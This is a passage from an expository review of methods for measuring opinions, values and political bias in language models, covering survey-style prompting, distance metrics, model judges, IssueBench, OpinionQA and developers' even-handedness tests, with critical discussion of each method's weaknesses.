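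The researchers used three styles of prompt. One was plain, one began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one included a worked example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the option labels and replaced the label letters with other symbols, such as numbers. For each change, they recorded how often the most probable answer changed and how much the whole distribution over answers shifted.

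All three methods gave unstable results, although larger models were more stable. Scoring whole answers was the most stable method. The distributions shifted less with it in every model, and the top answer changed less often in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Neither labels nor counted texts were consistently more stable than the other when the prompt style changed, but counted texts were more stable in the Llama and Qwen models when the options changed. Models that were sensitive to the prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the order and labels of the options.

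Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the version with the space. Reading the probability of one version instead of the other could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

The distributions of answers may seem stable partly because of the flattening described above. If a method pulls every distribution toward an even split, the distributions move less when the prompt changes, even though the model is no more consistent. Flattening has little effect on which answer comes out on top. This would explain why the distributions moved less in all the models, but the top answer became more stable in only some of them.

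Shen and colleagues note that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative. They therefore also tested whether the distributions respond to relevant information and whether they predict anything.

The first of these tests added a country to the prompt (the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico or Egypt) and checked whether the answers moved closer to those of people there. They did in every case except counted texts from the smallest Llama model. In most models, option labels improved the most. Counted texts hardly changed in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

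The researchers conclude that the country changes the model's underlying behaviour but that the generated text doesn't reflect this well. They also divided each unusable reply equally among the options, which dilutes any real change and could partly explain why the text showed so little. People who use a chatbot see only its text, so if naming Egypt changes the token probabilities but not the replies, counting the replies is the better guide to what users will read.

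The other test compared the distributions of survey answers with the models' ratings of actions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote scenarios and possible actions, GPT-4 checked them, and each model rated how much it favoured each action. In one scenario for the question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the main character either agrees or proposes an assisted living facility. The survey answers correlated only weakly with these ratings, at 0.1 to 0.3 in most cases. The correlation reached about 0.4 for counted texts in two Qwen models, and was absent or negative in smaller models and those that follow instructions poorly.

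Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested eight methods, including stated percentages, on a much larger scale. They generated 32 million answers with ten open models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. To simulate people, they described a survey participant in the prompt and instructed the model to predict that person's answer as a political scientist would. The data came from election studies in the United States and Germany and from the American Trends Panel.

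Reading the first token gave inconsistent answers. The researchers asked each question with and without option labels and in both orders, then measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the largest models, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the software restricted the output to valid options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text.

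Stated percentages came closest to the answers of population groups in three of the four surveys, although in the 2016 American election study their advantage over first-token probabilities was not statistically significant. This result makes sense for a prediction task, since a political scientist would also give percentages, but it is weak evidence that the percentages describe a model's default opinions. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token probabilities only for simulated surveys and leave open whether the recommendation applies to other uses.

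### Reasoning and decoding

Libovický's experiments show how much the settings can matter. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, either giving only a number or writing out their reasoning first. Libovický then rescaled each model's average answer to a question to between 0 and 1 and calculated the squared difference from the average human answer.

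For comparison, the mean squared difference between people in the United States and the United Kingdom was 0.009, and between people in Germany and Iran it was 0.069. When Mistral reasoned and the software sampled its answers, its difference from Americans was 0.022, about as large as the difference between some Western countries. With the same model and questions, and still with reasoning, greedy decoding gave a difference of 0.188, far larger than the difference between Germans and Iranians.

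Sampling brought all four models closer to the American averages than greedy decoding did, with or without reasoning. With sampling, reasoning brought three models closer to the averages, but EuroLLM's difference rose from 0.059 to 0.125. With greedy decoding, reasoning brought two models closer and moved two further away. Libovický recommends combining reasoning with sampling, partly because this is closer to how people use chatbots.

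Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, including in two Qwen models trained to reason. Their results don't necessarily conflict with Libovický's, because their models predicted the answers of individuals described to them, while Libovický's answered general questions. Whether reasoning makes a model's answers more human-like seems to depend on the model and the task. Being more human-like doesn't make the answers a better record of the model's own opinions.

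### Measuring the distance

Researchers calculate the distribution of human answers, $q$, from survey responses, usually weighted to correct for some groups being less likely to take part. They can then choose among several measures of how far the model's distribution, $p$, is from $q$.

The Wasserstein distance treats the distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, so it is also known as the earth mover's distance. Moving probability from "strongly agree" to "agree" costs less than moving it to "strongly disagree". For $K$ ordered options that are one step apart, it is

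$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \right|$$

The largest possible value is $K-1$, so $1 - W/(K-1)$ gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. It compares each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

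This measure suits questions whose options have no natural order, such as which party someone voted for. On an ordered scale, it loses information about how far apart the options are. If everyone strongly agrees, a model that always outputs "agree" and one that always outputs "strongly disagree" both receive the maximum distance of 1.

Some researchers, such as Moore and colleagues, report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance. Readers need to know which one a study uses, because a distance of 0.20 is a divergence of 0.04.

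Correlation measures how closely a model's average answers rise and fall with people's from one question to another. If people agree more with a higher retirement age than with a longer working week, and a model does too, this raises the correlation. But a model whose average answer is exactly one step higher than people's on every question still has a correlation of 1.

Accuracy on individual respondents is the share of people whose answers the model predicts correctly. When one answer is much more common than the others, a model can achieve high accuracy by always predicting it. Ahnert and colleagues therefore use an F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it predicts an option with how often it predicts that option for the people who chose it. They average the scores across options so that rare answers count as much as common ones. By this measure, allowing only valid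 options did significantly better than using first-token probabilities on the three election surveys, but not on the American Trends Panel.

No model should be expected to reach a perfect score, because people don't always answer as their descriptions suggest. For example, one participant in the 2016 election study, an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas, reported voting for Hillary Clinton.

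An invented example shows how differently these measures can rank the same answers. Suppose the shares of people choosing each of four ordered options are 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20. The last column of the table gives the chance that an answer drawn from the row's distribution matches a randomly chosen person's answer.

| Source of the answers | Distribution | 1 − Wasserstein/3 | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | Matches a random person |
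|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the population | 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Model that uses only the middle options | 0, 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 34% |
| Model that always picks the third option | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 40% |
| Uniform random answers | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 25% |

For the model that uses only the middle options, the running totals are 0, 0.60 and 1.00, compared with 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80 for people. The differences add up to 0.5, which gives $1 - 0.5/3 \approx 0.83$. For the random answers, the differences add up to 0.3, which gives 0.90.

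By both distance measures, the random answers are closer to the population's answers than either model's are, even though their distribution would be the same for a question about abortion or trust in the police. Closeness to people's answers is therefore not evidence that a model has an opinion. Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers reverses the ranking, and the model that always picks the most common answer scores higher than even an exact copy of the population's distribution.

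A useful check is to calculate the score random answers would get on the same questions. Correlation across questions also helps detect random answering, because the expected average of random answers is the same for every question. Only a model's improvement over such simple strategies should count in its favor.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

The Wasserstein score in the example comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). They built OpinionQA from 1,498 American Trends Panel questions and compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. They took each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the option labels.

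Many of the questions offer a "refused" option, which doesn't fit on an ordered scale. The researchers left it out when calculating the distance and measured its probability separately. Refusal rates were low, as low as 1 to 2% in models trained on human feedback. These rates count only the listed option, so they miss any probability the models gave to explaining why they wouldn't answer.

All 60 groups represented the public better than any of the models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change. Base models were closest to moderates and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models with further training were closer to liberals and to people with more education and higher incomes.

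The most advanced of the nine models, text-davinci-003, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. For example, it put nearly all its probability on approving of Joe Biden, although Democrats were divided. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look representative of Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues therefore argue for comparing whole distributions of answers.

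But this comparison also gives high scores to models that spread their answers evenly. The base model ada scored higher than all eight other models for every ideological and income group in the main results, from 0.79 for very liberal people to 0.83 for those with the lowest incomes, though it can't share the politics of all these groups. It was also the only model that didn't come closer to a group when the prompt told it to answer as a member. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that base models give near-random answers, which would explain both results.

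For the other models, the prompts brought modest improvements but removed none of the differences in how well the models represented each group. Even these improvements may be overstated. The researchers tried three ways of describing the group and, for each question, kept the one that came closest to the human answers, which is possible only when those answers are already known.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. *CultureBank* (2024) reuses the test for its own models and describes the procedure. The prompt asks how someone from a particular country would respond and ends just before the letter of the answer. The researcher reads the probability the model assigns to each letter and calculates 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between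 these probabilities and the distribution of that country's answers. The final score is the average over questions and countries.

The version that names a country in the prompt measures a model's knowledge of other people's opinions. A model could predict Egyptians' answers perfectly and still give very different answers when the prompt names no country. The score also uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, so it doesn't distinguish near misses from large errors on questions with ordered answers.

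### Comparing models with individual Europeans

Later studies have used newer models and more detailed human data. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The survey questions cover topics such as trust, climate change and gender equality, and include 21 of Schwartz's portraits.

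The researchers asked each question 20 times in English and took each model's most common answer. They then scored how near the model's choice $y$ was to a person's choice $x$ on a scale with $R$ options:

$$s = 1 - \frac{|x - y|}{R}$$

A person's score for a model is the average of $s$ over all the questions.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a refusal or an invalid answer in 20.8% of runs, and Mistral Large in 0.8%. To compare all the models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. One was about where respondents place themselves between left and right, and another was about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The scores therefore leave out some of the questions on which political differences would be clearest.

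The average score ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but a high score is hard to interpret. When one fixed answer represents the model, the answer closest to a group's answers on average is the group's median, so moderate answers score well. In the four-option example, always choosing the third option is on average 0.7 steps from a person's answer, while always choosing the first is 1.7 steps away. Wightman and colleagues observe that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models with the highest scores, tend to choose the middle of the scale.

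The differences between groups of people are more informative than the scores. Wightman and colleagues calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint, and concluded that a habit of giving extreme or moderate answers doesn't explain their main findings, though it may contribute. When they resampled the models' answers, the scores varied considerably, but the pattern of differences stayed stable.

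Models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and less religious commitment. Closeness differed by 0.04 between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their household income. It differed by 0.09, or nearly half a step on a five-point scale, between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the most distant. Adjusting for 15 characteristics such as education, age and religion hardly changed the differences between countries, so the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria wasn't due to the make-up of their populations.

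The choice of questions changed this result. On the full set, country alone explained about as much of the variation between people's scores as all 15 characteristics together, or more. On Schwartz's portraits, it explained much less for most models. The researchers suggest that the broader questions partly reflect a country's political climate. Some of the other differences may come from a few questions about gay rights and gender equality, on which most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights. A group's distance from the models on "values" may therefore largely reflect its opinions on those issues.

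### Whether the answers fit together

All the scores so far treat each question separately. Suppose the same half of the population supports both a higher retirement age and lower taxes. A model whose answer to each question is an independent coin toss matches both percentages exactly, but it misses the connection between the two opinions.

Libovický's self-correlation distance measures such connections. In the survey, the correlation $r_{ij}$ shows how strongly people's answers to questions $i$ and $j$ go together. For the model, each simulated interview counts as one respondent, and Libovický calculates the same correlations across interviews. Up to a scaling factor, the distance between the two sets of correlations is

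$$D \propto \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r_{ij}^{\text{model}} - r_{ij}^{\text{people}}\right)^2}$$

This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between the populations of different countries, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between the models and Americans. Mistral with reasoning and sampling, which had come closest to the American averages, had a distance of 1.62. Its answers were more strongly connected with each other than people's are, especially on social and political topics.

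Libovický interprets this as a sign that models produce typical, overly consistent respondents. The procedure may have strengthened the effect, because each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in the context. A model that has just supported a larger role for religion may give later answers that fit that position. Asking each question in a separate conversation would remove this influence, but the researcher would then have no simulated respondents whose answers could be correlated.

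## Measuring opinions and values in free text

People ask chatbots for an essay on pensions, the background to a strike, or advice on lending money to a brother. To measure opinions and values in the replies, a researcher collects or writes such requests, samples several replies to each, sorts the replies into categories and adds up the results. A study can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, so another language model, known as a model judge, usually sorts them, and its mistakes carry over into the results.

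### From a request to a score

Requests from chat logs are the most realistic, but they cover topics unevenly. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, sorted real requests by six topics, three purposes and three positions the user might take. Only 7 of the 54 combinations had more than 50 requests. Researchers who want to compare topics or positions therefore have to write requests themselves, fill in templates, or have a model generate them.

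The categories need definitions. If an essay gives four arguments for a higher retirement age and one against, one reader may call it favourable and another balanced. Chalkidis points out that "neutral" can cover a reply that presents both sides, one that declines to commit, and one that is ambivalent. Many researchers leave such decisions to the judge. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 50 measurements that researchers had made with language models, mostly by having the models label text. In 29 of these, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive".

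Dropping refusals can also distort the result. If a model writes every requested speech for a higher retirement age but refuses half of those against it, dropping the refusals removes the clearest sign of a lean. As with closed questions, an average can also hide a mix of opposing answers.

### IssueBench

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built requests from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They removed non-English messages and those about subjects such as coding, used GPT-4 to find the political ones, and grouped these by similarity. The groups yielded 212 issues, including capitalism, AI regulation and the Yugoslav Wars.

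The templates came from the users' requests for help with writing. Four graduate students deleted the issue and any hint of a position from each request but kept everything else, including the spelling mistakes. One template asks for a "poeem" about whatever issue the researchers insert. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, so the full set contains

$$3{,}916 \text{ templates} \times 212 \text{ issues} \times 3 \text{ versions} = 2{,}490{,}576 \text{ requests}$$

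The experiments used 1,000 templates and five sampled replies per request at temperature 1, giving 5,000 replies from each model on each neutrally worded issue.

A language model acting as judge sorted the replies into five stances, from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. "Mostly pro" meant that a text overwhelmingly stressed the positive side but briefly mentioned the other. To choose the judge, two of the researchers labelled 500 replies by hand, disagreeing on 14, and compared their labels with those of 13 language models. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 0.77 averaged over the categories. The score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" with "mostly". The judge hardly ever labelled a pro text as con, or the reverse.

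The researchers tested eight models, current in November 2024, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families. They counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its replies fell into the same category. Every model had a clear stance on at least 70% of the issues, even though the requests didn't ask for a particular side. The models' stances were very similar. On the 20 issues where the researchers compared them with US voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Users could get either side of most issues by asking for it, but less easily where the model's default stance was strong.

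A "clear stance" can be neutral, however. GPT-4o mini had a clear stance on 180 of the 212 issues, but on 69 of those it was neutral or ambivalent. On the other 111, most of its texts took a side. The 212 issues include 25 about crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, where few people would want a balanced essay. Even if all 25 are among the 111, the model took a side on 86 others. This is good evidence that the model favored one side on many issues, though the cut-off at half is crude. A model with 45% "only pro" and 45% "mostly pro" replies would count as having no clear stance.

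### How a judge's leanings enter the score

Suppose a model writes 50 essays in favour of a higher retirement age and 50 against. The judge labels all the essays against it correctly, but labels 10 of those in favour as neutral because it treats their arguments as common sense. Although 90% of the labels are correct, they show 40 essays in favour and 50 against, so the model appears to oppose the reform even though its essays were evenly split.

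With enough human labels, a researcher can correct for such errors. Let $o$ be the share of all texts that the judge labels as favourable, $t$ the share of truly favourable texts that it labels that way, and $f$ the share of other texts that it wrongly labels as favourable. The true share is then

$$\pi = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

In the example, $o$ is 0.4, $t$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0, which gives the correct share of 0.5. This works only if $t$ and $f$ are the same for the texts people labelled as for the rest, and they may differ across topics or models.

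Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, show that agreement between judges can depend heavily on the model under test. Three judges scored replies from seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and three closed ones. Each pair of judges agreed on the broad category (for, neutral or against) for 70 to 78% of the open models' replies, but for only 40 to 58% of the closed models' replies. On 200 replies that people also scored, the median of the three judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85 and fell on the same side in 80.5% of cases. But all 200 came from open models, so the check didn't cover the closed models' replies, on which the judges disagreed most.

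A judge's lean distorts comparisons less. If a judge places every text 0.3 points too far to the left, the difference between two versions of a prompt stays the same. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured such differences, and using a single judge changed them by only 0.09 points on average. They also counted how often the open models switched sides when the wording of an open question changed. This rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5% depending on the judge, because whether a text counts as having switched sides depends on where the judge places the neutral point.

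Some judges also grade their own answers. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the eight models tested in IssueBench, and all three judges in *Framing the Narrative* were among the ten models tested. Chalkidis avoided this by using three judges from developers in China, the EU and the United States, none of which had made the models under test. The judges agreed well overall, but least on the war in Ukraine, where the Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed most from the other two. Chalkidis didn't compare any of the judges with people, and agreement among the judges is weak evidence of accuracy, as it was for the models that matched survey questions to Schwartz's values.

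Human labels are the usual remedy, but researchers often collect too few. Desai and colleagues found no validation at all for 8 of the 50 measurements, and one study had checked only 50 of 68,000 posts. Labellers also have political views. In IssueBench, the labellers were two of the researchers. They agreed almost perfectly, but we can't tell from this whether a conservative and a progressive would have agreed. Another approach treats readers' impressions as the measurement. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business. This is the right measure for a developer who wants people to trust its model, but it is less suitable for locating the model's position, because a text can seem slanted to readers who simply disagree with it.

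### Requests that carry a stance of their own

IssueBench covers only requests for writing. Chalkidis added requests for information and for the model's opinion, and suspected that templates would work badly for these new types. The phrase inserted into the templates has to be grammatical in all of them, which makes it stiff and can give it a political slant. Chalkidis compared the template requests with complete requests written by Claude Opus 4.8, which was given detailed instructions and 20 real requests per topic as examples. Each method produced 2,700 requests on immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts.

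Three people then ranked sets of three requests (one real, one templated and one synthetic) by how likely a person was to have typed them. They ranked the real and synthetic requests about equally and the templated ones lower. Three language models separated the templated requests from the rest even more sharply. A model may answer differently when it recognises a test, but the study didn't examine whether this happened.

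To compare the resulting stances, Chalkidis subtracted the midpoint of the five-point scale from the average score of the $N$ replies that weren't refusals:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k - 3$$

The lean runs from −2 to +2, and on climate change a negative value means the reply favours urgent action. When a neutral user asked for information on the climate, GPT 5.4 mini had a lean of −1.63 with templates but only −0.39 with synthetic requests. Across all 18 combinations of topic and purpose with a neutral user, its replies were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with synthetic requests. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the methods. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

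The inserted phrases explain much of this. The neutral phrase for climate was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that some response is needed, and the one for Ukraine mentioned "the Russian invasion". Chalkidis wrote these phrases, while the neutral versions in IssueBench are mostly plain names such as "capitalism". Some of those names may also be slanted, but we can't assume the error is the same size in both studies.

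The synthetic requests may err in the other direction. Claude was instructed to write neutral requests that convey an even-handed user, and in one of them the user asks what a fair solution acceptable to both Israelis and Palestinians would look like. Such a question invites a balanced reply, so a lean near zero may show that the model adapted to an even-handed user, just as it adapts to a partisan one.

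Macmillan-Scott and colleagues studied this kind of adaptation, which they call ideological mimicry, with both closed and open questions. They asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, about contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment they changed only the contested terms, for example from "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented migrants". In another they built a premise into the question, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to economic growth.

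Contested terms and premises both moved answers toward the side they suggested, in every model and both formats. However, two of the effects of premises on closed answers could have been chance once the researchers allowed for similarities within topics. Contested terms had more effect on closed answers than on open ones in nine of the ten models. In the open models, they reversed the side taken in 24% of pairs of closed questions and about 10% of pairs of open ones. Premises had more effect on open answers than on closed ones in eight models.

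Scoring may partly explain why premises had a larger effect on open answers. A question that mentions pressure on hospitals will probably get a reply about hospitals, and a judge may read this as opposition to immigration. The closed version was also a different task, in which the models rated their agreement with separate statements for each side, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable. In the open models, the scores from closed and open questions correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side in 71% of cases. Free text avoids the problems with option order and labels, but it depends just as much on how the user asks the question.

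### Developers' tests and paired requests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for political bias. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

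By this standard, any political opinion is a fault, whichever side it favours. The score therefore measures departures from a rule of neutrality and doesn't place the model on the left or the right. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones, but the models may not be the cause, since the two sets of questions could differ in how provocative they are.

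OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because it also includes responses on nonpolitical topics. The GPT-5 thinking model was both the judge and one of the models tested. OpenAI used its own example answers to refine the judge's scoring, but even these answers, written to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero for bias.

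Anthropic's test of even-handedness, published in November 2025, compares two replies instead of scoring one. Each pair of requests asks for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, and the model passes if it helps with both or declines both. A model can therefore write very one-sided essays and still do well if it does so for both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 also judged replies to 250 prompts as a check, and its results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

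Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran Anthropic's public set of requests on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. But the researchers were more interested in asymmetries that a reader wouldn't notice in a single reply. They paired 50 topics with counterparts from the other side of US politics, such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked the models for texts for and against each. A judge compared the two replies using a list of 38 techniques, including selective use of facts and extra caveats for one side. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm done by Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique.

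GPT-5.5 scored 38% on this measure, called sentiment consistency, and the best existing model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47%. GPT-5.5 looks fair on one test and biased on the other mainly because the tests measure different things.

| Test | What the judge compares | What counts as bias | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One reply with a set of rules | Opinions, one-sided coverage, amplifying or dismissing the user's view, unjustified refusals | A difference between two replies that each look fair |
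| Anthropic | Replies to requests from opposing sides | Helping one side more than the other | A lean in replies to neutral requests |
| Phan and colleagues | Replies about counterpart topics | Different tone, caveats or emphasis | Real differences between the topics |

The 38% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so fair criticism of each would differ. Comparing pairs from the same side, such as two Democratic presidents, would show how much asymmetry the judge finds when politics can't be the reason. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, though other judges ranked the models in the same order.

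Phan and colleagues' second measure, helpfulness consistency, is an average of how helpful the replies are, despite its name. The judge rates each reply separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. If these ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that always helps one side and never the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both. The measure can still catch models that achieve balance by being vague. When the researchers gave Claude models a published Anthropic instruction to be even-handed, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

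### Values in advice and arguments

An opinion can be scored by which side it takes, but a single piece of advice can express several values or none. ValueBench (Ren et al., 2024) simplifies scoring by turning questionnaire items into requests for advice, each measuring a value the researchers chose in advance. For example, a statement about the importance of a safe life might become a user's question about whether to turn down a risky job abroad. Another model then rates how far the free-text reply leans toward "yes" or "no".

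Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, let the text determine which values to score. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, first has a language model break a text into "perceptions", short statements that each reveal how the writer sees something. Advice to cancel a holiday and visit a sick aunt might yield the perception that caring for relatives matters more than leisure. A second model, trained for the purpose, decides whether the perception is relevant to a given value, such as benevolence. If it is, and if the perception supports or opposes the value, the score is

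$$w = P(\text{support}) - P(\text{oppose})$$

The model's overall score for the value is the average over all the perceptions that received a score. The same procedure works with any list of values.

The researchers tested 17 models with this method, with a questionnaire and with ValueBench. They looked at four pairs of scales that should agree because they measure related values, such as individualism and self-direction. The average correlation within these pairs was 0.57 with the new method, 0.21 with the questionnaire and −0.01 with ValueBench. With the two older methods, nearly all of Schwartz's values also correlated positively with each other, including those that should conflict, and centring the scores didn't fix this.

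But the scoring model may have produced some of the agreement. It learned in training which statements support which values, so it may give related values similar scores for any text. Ye and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their good results, although they regard it as a strength. A judge's politics can affect scores in a similar way, but here the influence would come from a theory of how values fit together. In a test on human blogs, the model's scores for the four broadest groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an established method that counts value-related words.

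The new method also predicted which models would do well on a safety benchmark more accurately (86%) than ValueBench (68%) or the questionnaire (57%). But the comparison favours the new method, because in this test it scored the models' replies to prompts from the benchmark's own collection, while the other two methods predicted safety from answers to unrelated questions.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaires with generated text more directly. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered moral judgement questions, a moral foundations questionnaire and open-ended prompts. Both models scored very high on the two closed formats and much lower on the open-ended prompts. Yao and colleagues conclude that closed questions measure a model's knowledge of the approved answer, while free text shows whether its behaviour matches that answer.

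This may be right, but the prompts could also explain the drop. The platform generates new test items and keeps those that bring out values and reveal the largest differences between models. A model will probably score lower on items chosen to challenge it than on a published questionnaire. The selection also affects a second comparison, in which four newer models scored similarly on a fixed test but differed clearly on the generated items. The differences may be real, but a user with ordinary questions might hardly notice them.

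#### The length of the reply

If a model holds certain values, they should appear in both its short and long replies. Nair and Wang (*Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, 2025) tested this with 1,360 everyday dilemmas and five small models, each in a base and a further-trained version. For the short replies, the model chose between two actions, and Nair and Wang inferred its values from its choices. For the long replies, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most, and GPT-4o assigned values to each argument.

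A value's score in the long replies depended on how early it appeared. If value $v$ first appears in argument $a_r$ of reply $r$, and each reply has $k$ arguments, the score over the $n$ replies that mention it is

$$w_v = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{a_r}{k}$$

A value that always appears first in a list of five gets −0.2, and one that always appears last gets −1.

The values inferred from short replies correlated only weakly with those inferred from long ones. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with lists of 5. Further training improved consistency modestly.

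The task changed along with the length, since choosing an action is different from ordering arguments. The models were also told to put their preferred values first, which users rarely ask for. And repeated samples of the same long reply differed, especially for OLMo 7B, one of the weaker models, so some of the disagreement was noise. Comparing the lists with each other is more useful because the task stays the same. That comparison suggests that even with these small models, researchers should fix the reply length or report results for each length separately.

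#### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) avoided the problem of writing requests by using real conversations. They started with 700,000 anonymised conversations that users had with Claude in one week of February 2025. They kept the roughly 308,000 in which the reply involved some judgement and had a Claude model extract the values it expressed. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that a reply stated or showed.

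This produced 3,307 values, which the researchers grouped into a taxonomy with five top-level categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Some values, such as transparency, appeared in many contexts. Others were context-specific, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in replies about controversial events.

This method is as close to ordinary use as any described here, but its results depend on what users happened to ask. If people started bringing more relationship problems to Claude, the value "healthy boundaries" would appear more often in the data even if the model hadn't changed. The same problem affects comparisons between companies, whose users ask about different things. The definition of a value is also looser than Schwartz's or Rokeach's. Clarity, for example, may be more a standard for good writing than a principle that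 guides behaviour across situations. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis, because the conversations are private.

### Opinion or compliance?

When a user asks for a speech in favour of a higher retirement age and gets one, the speech shows that the model follows instructions. Chalkidis argues that requests for writing mostly measure this instruction-following. With synthetic requests on climate change, the user's side changed GPT 5.4 mini's lean much more when the user requested a text than when the user asked for the model's opinion. The lean was −1.98 in texts requested for urgent action and +1.00 in texts requested for the other side. When users with the same views asked for the model's opinion, the leans were −1.04 and −0.14.

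A stance is stronger evidence of the model's own view when the request is neutral. A user who asks for a blog post about the retirement age hasn't named a side, so the model isn't following an instruction when it picks one. This is why Röttger and colleagues call the result a default stance. However, some formats, such as campaign speeches, call for taking a side, and a model may choose the side that such texts usually take. Using 1,000 templates keeps any one format from dominating the result, but many of the formats may also call for taking a side.

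A model that writes what users on both sides request can still show a lean if its texts take a stronger position for one side. GPT 5.4 mini's texts went almost to the end of the scale for users who wanted urgent climate action, but only halfway for the others. Its texts on immigration had a lean of −1.82 for users who favoured more open policies and +0.85 for those who favoured restrictions. These results only suggest a lean, because Chalkidis didn't check that the requests from the two sides were equally forceful, and the evidence on climate change limits what an accurate text can say against urgent action.

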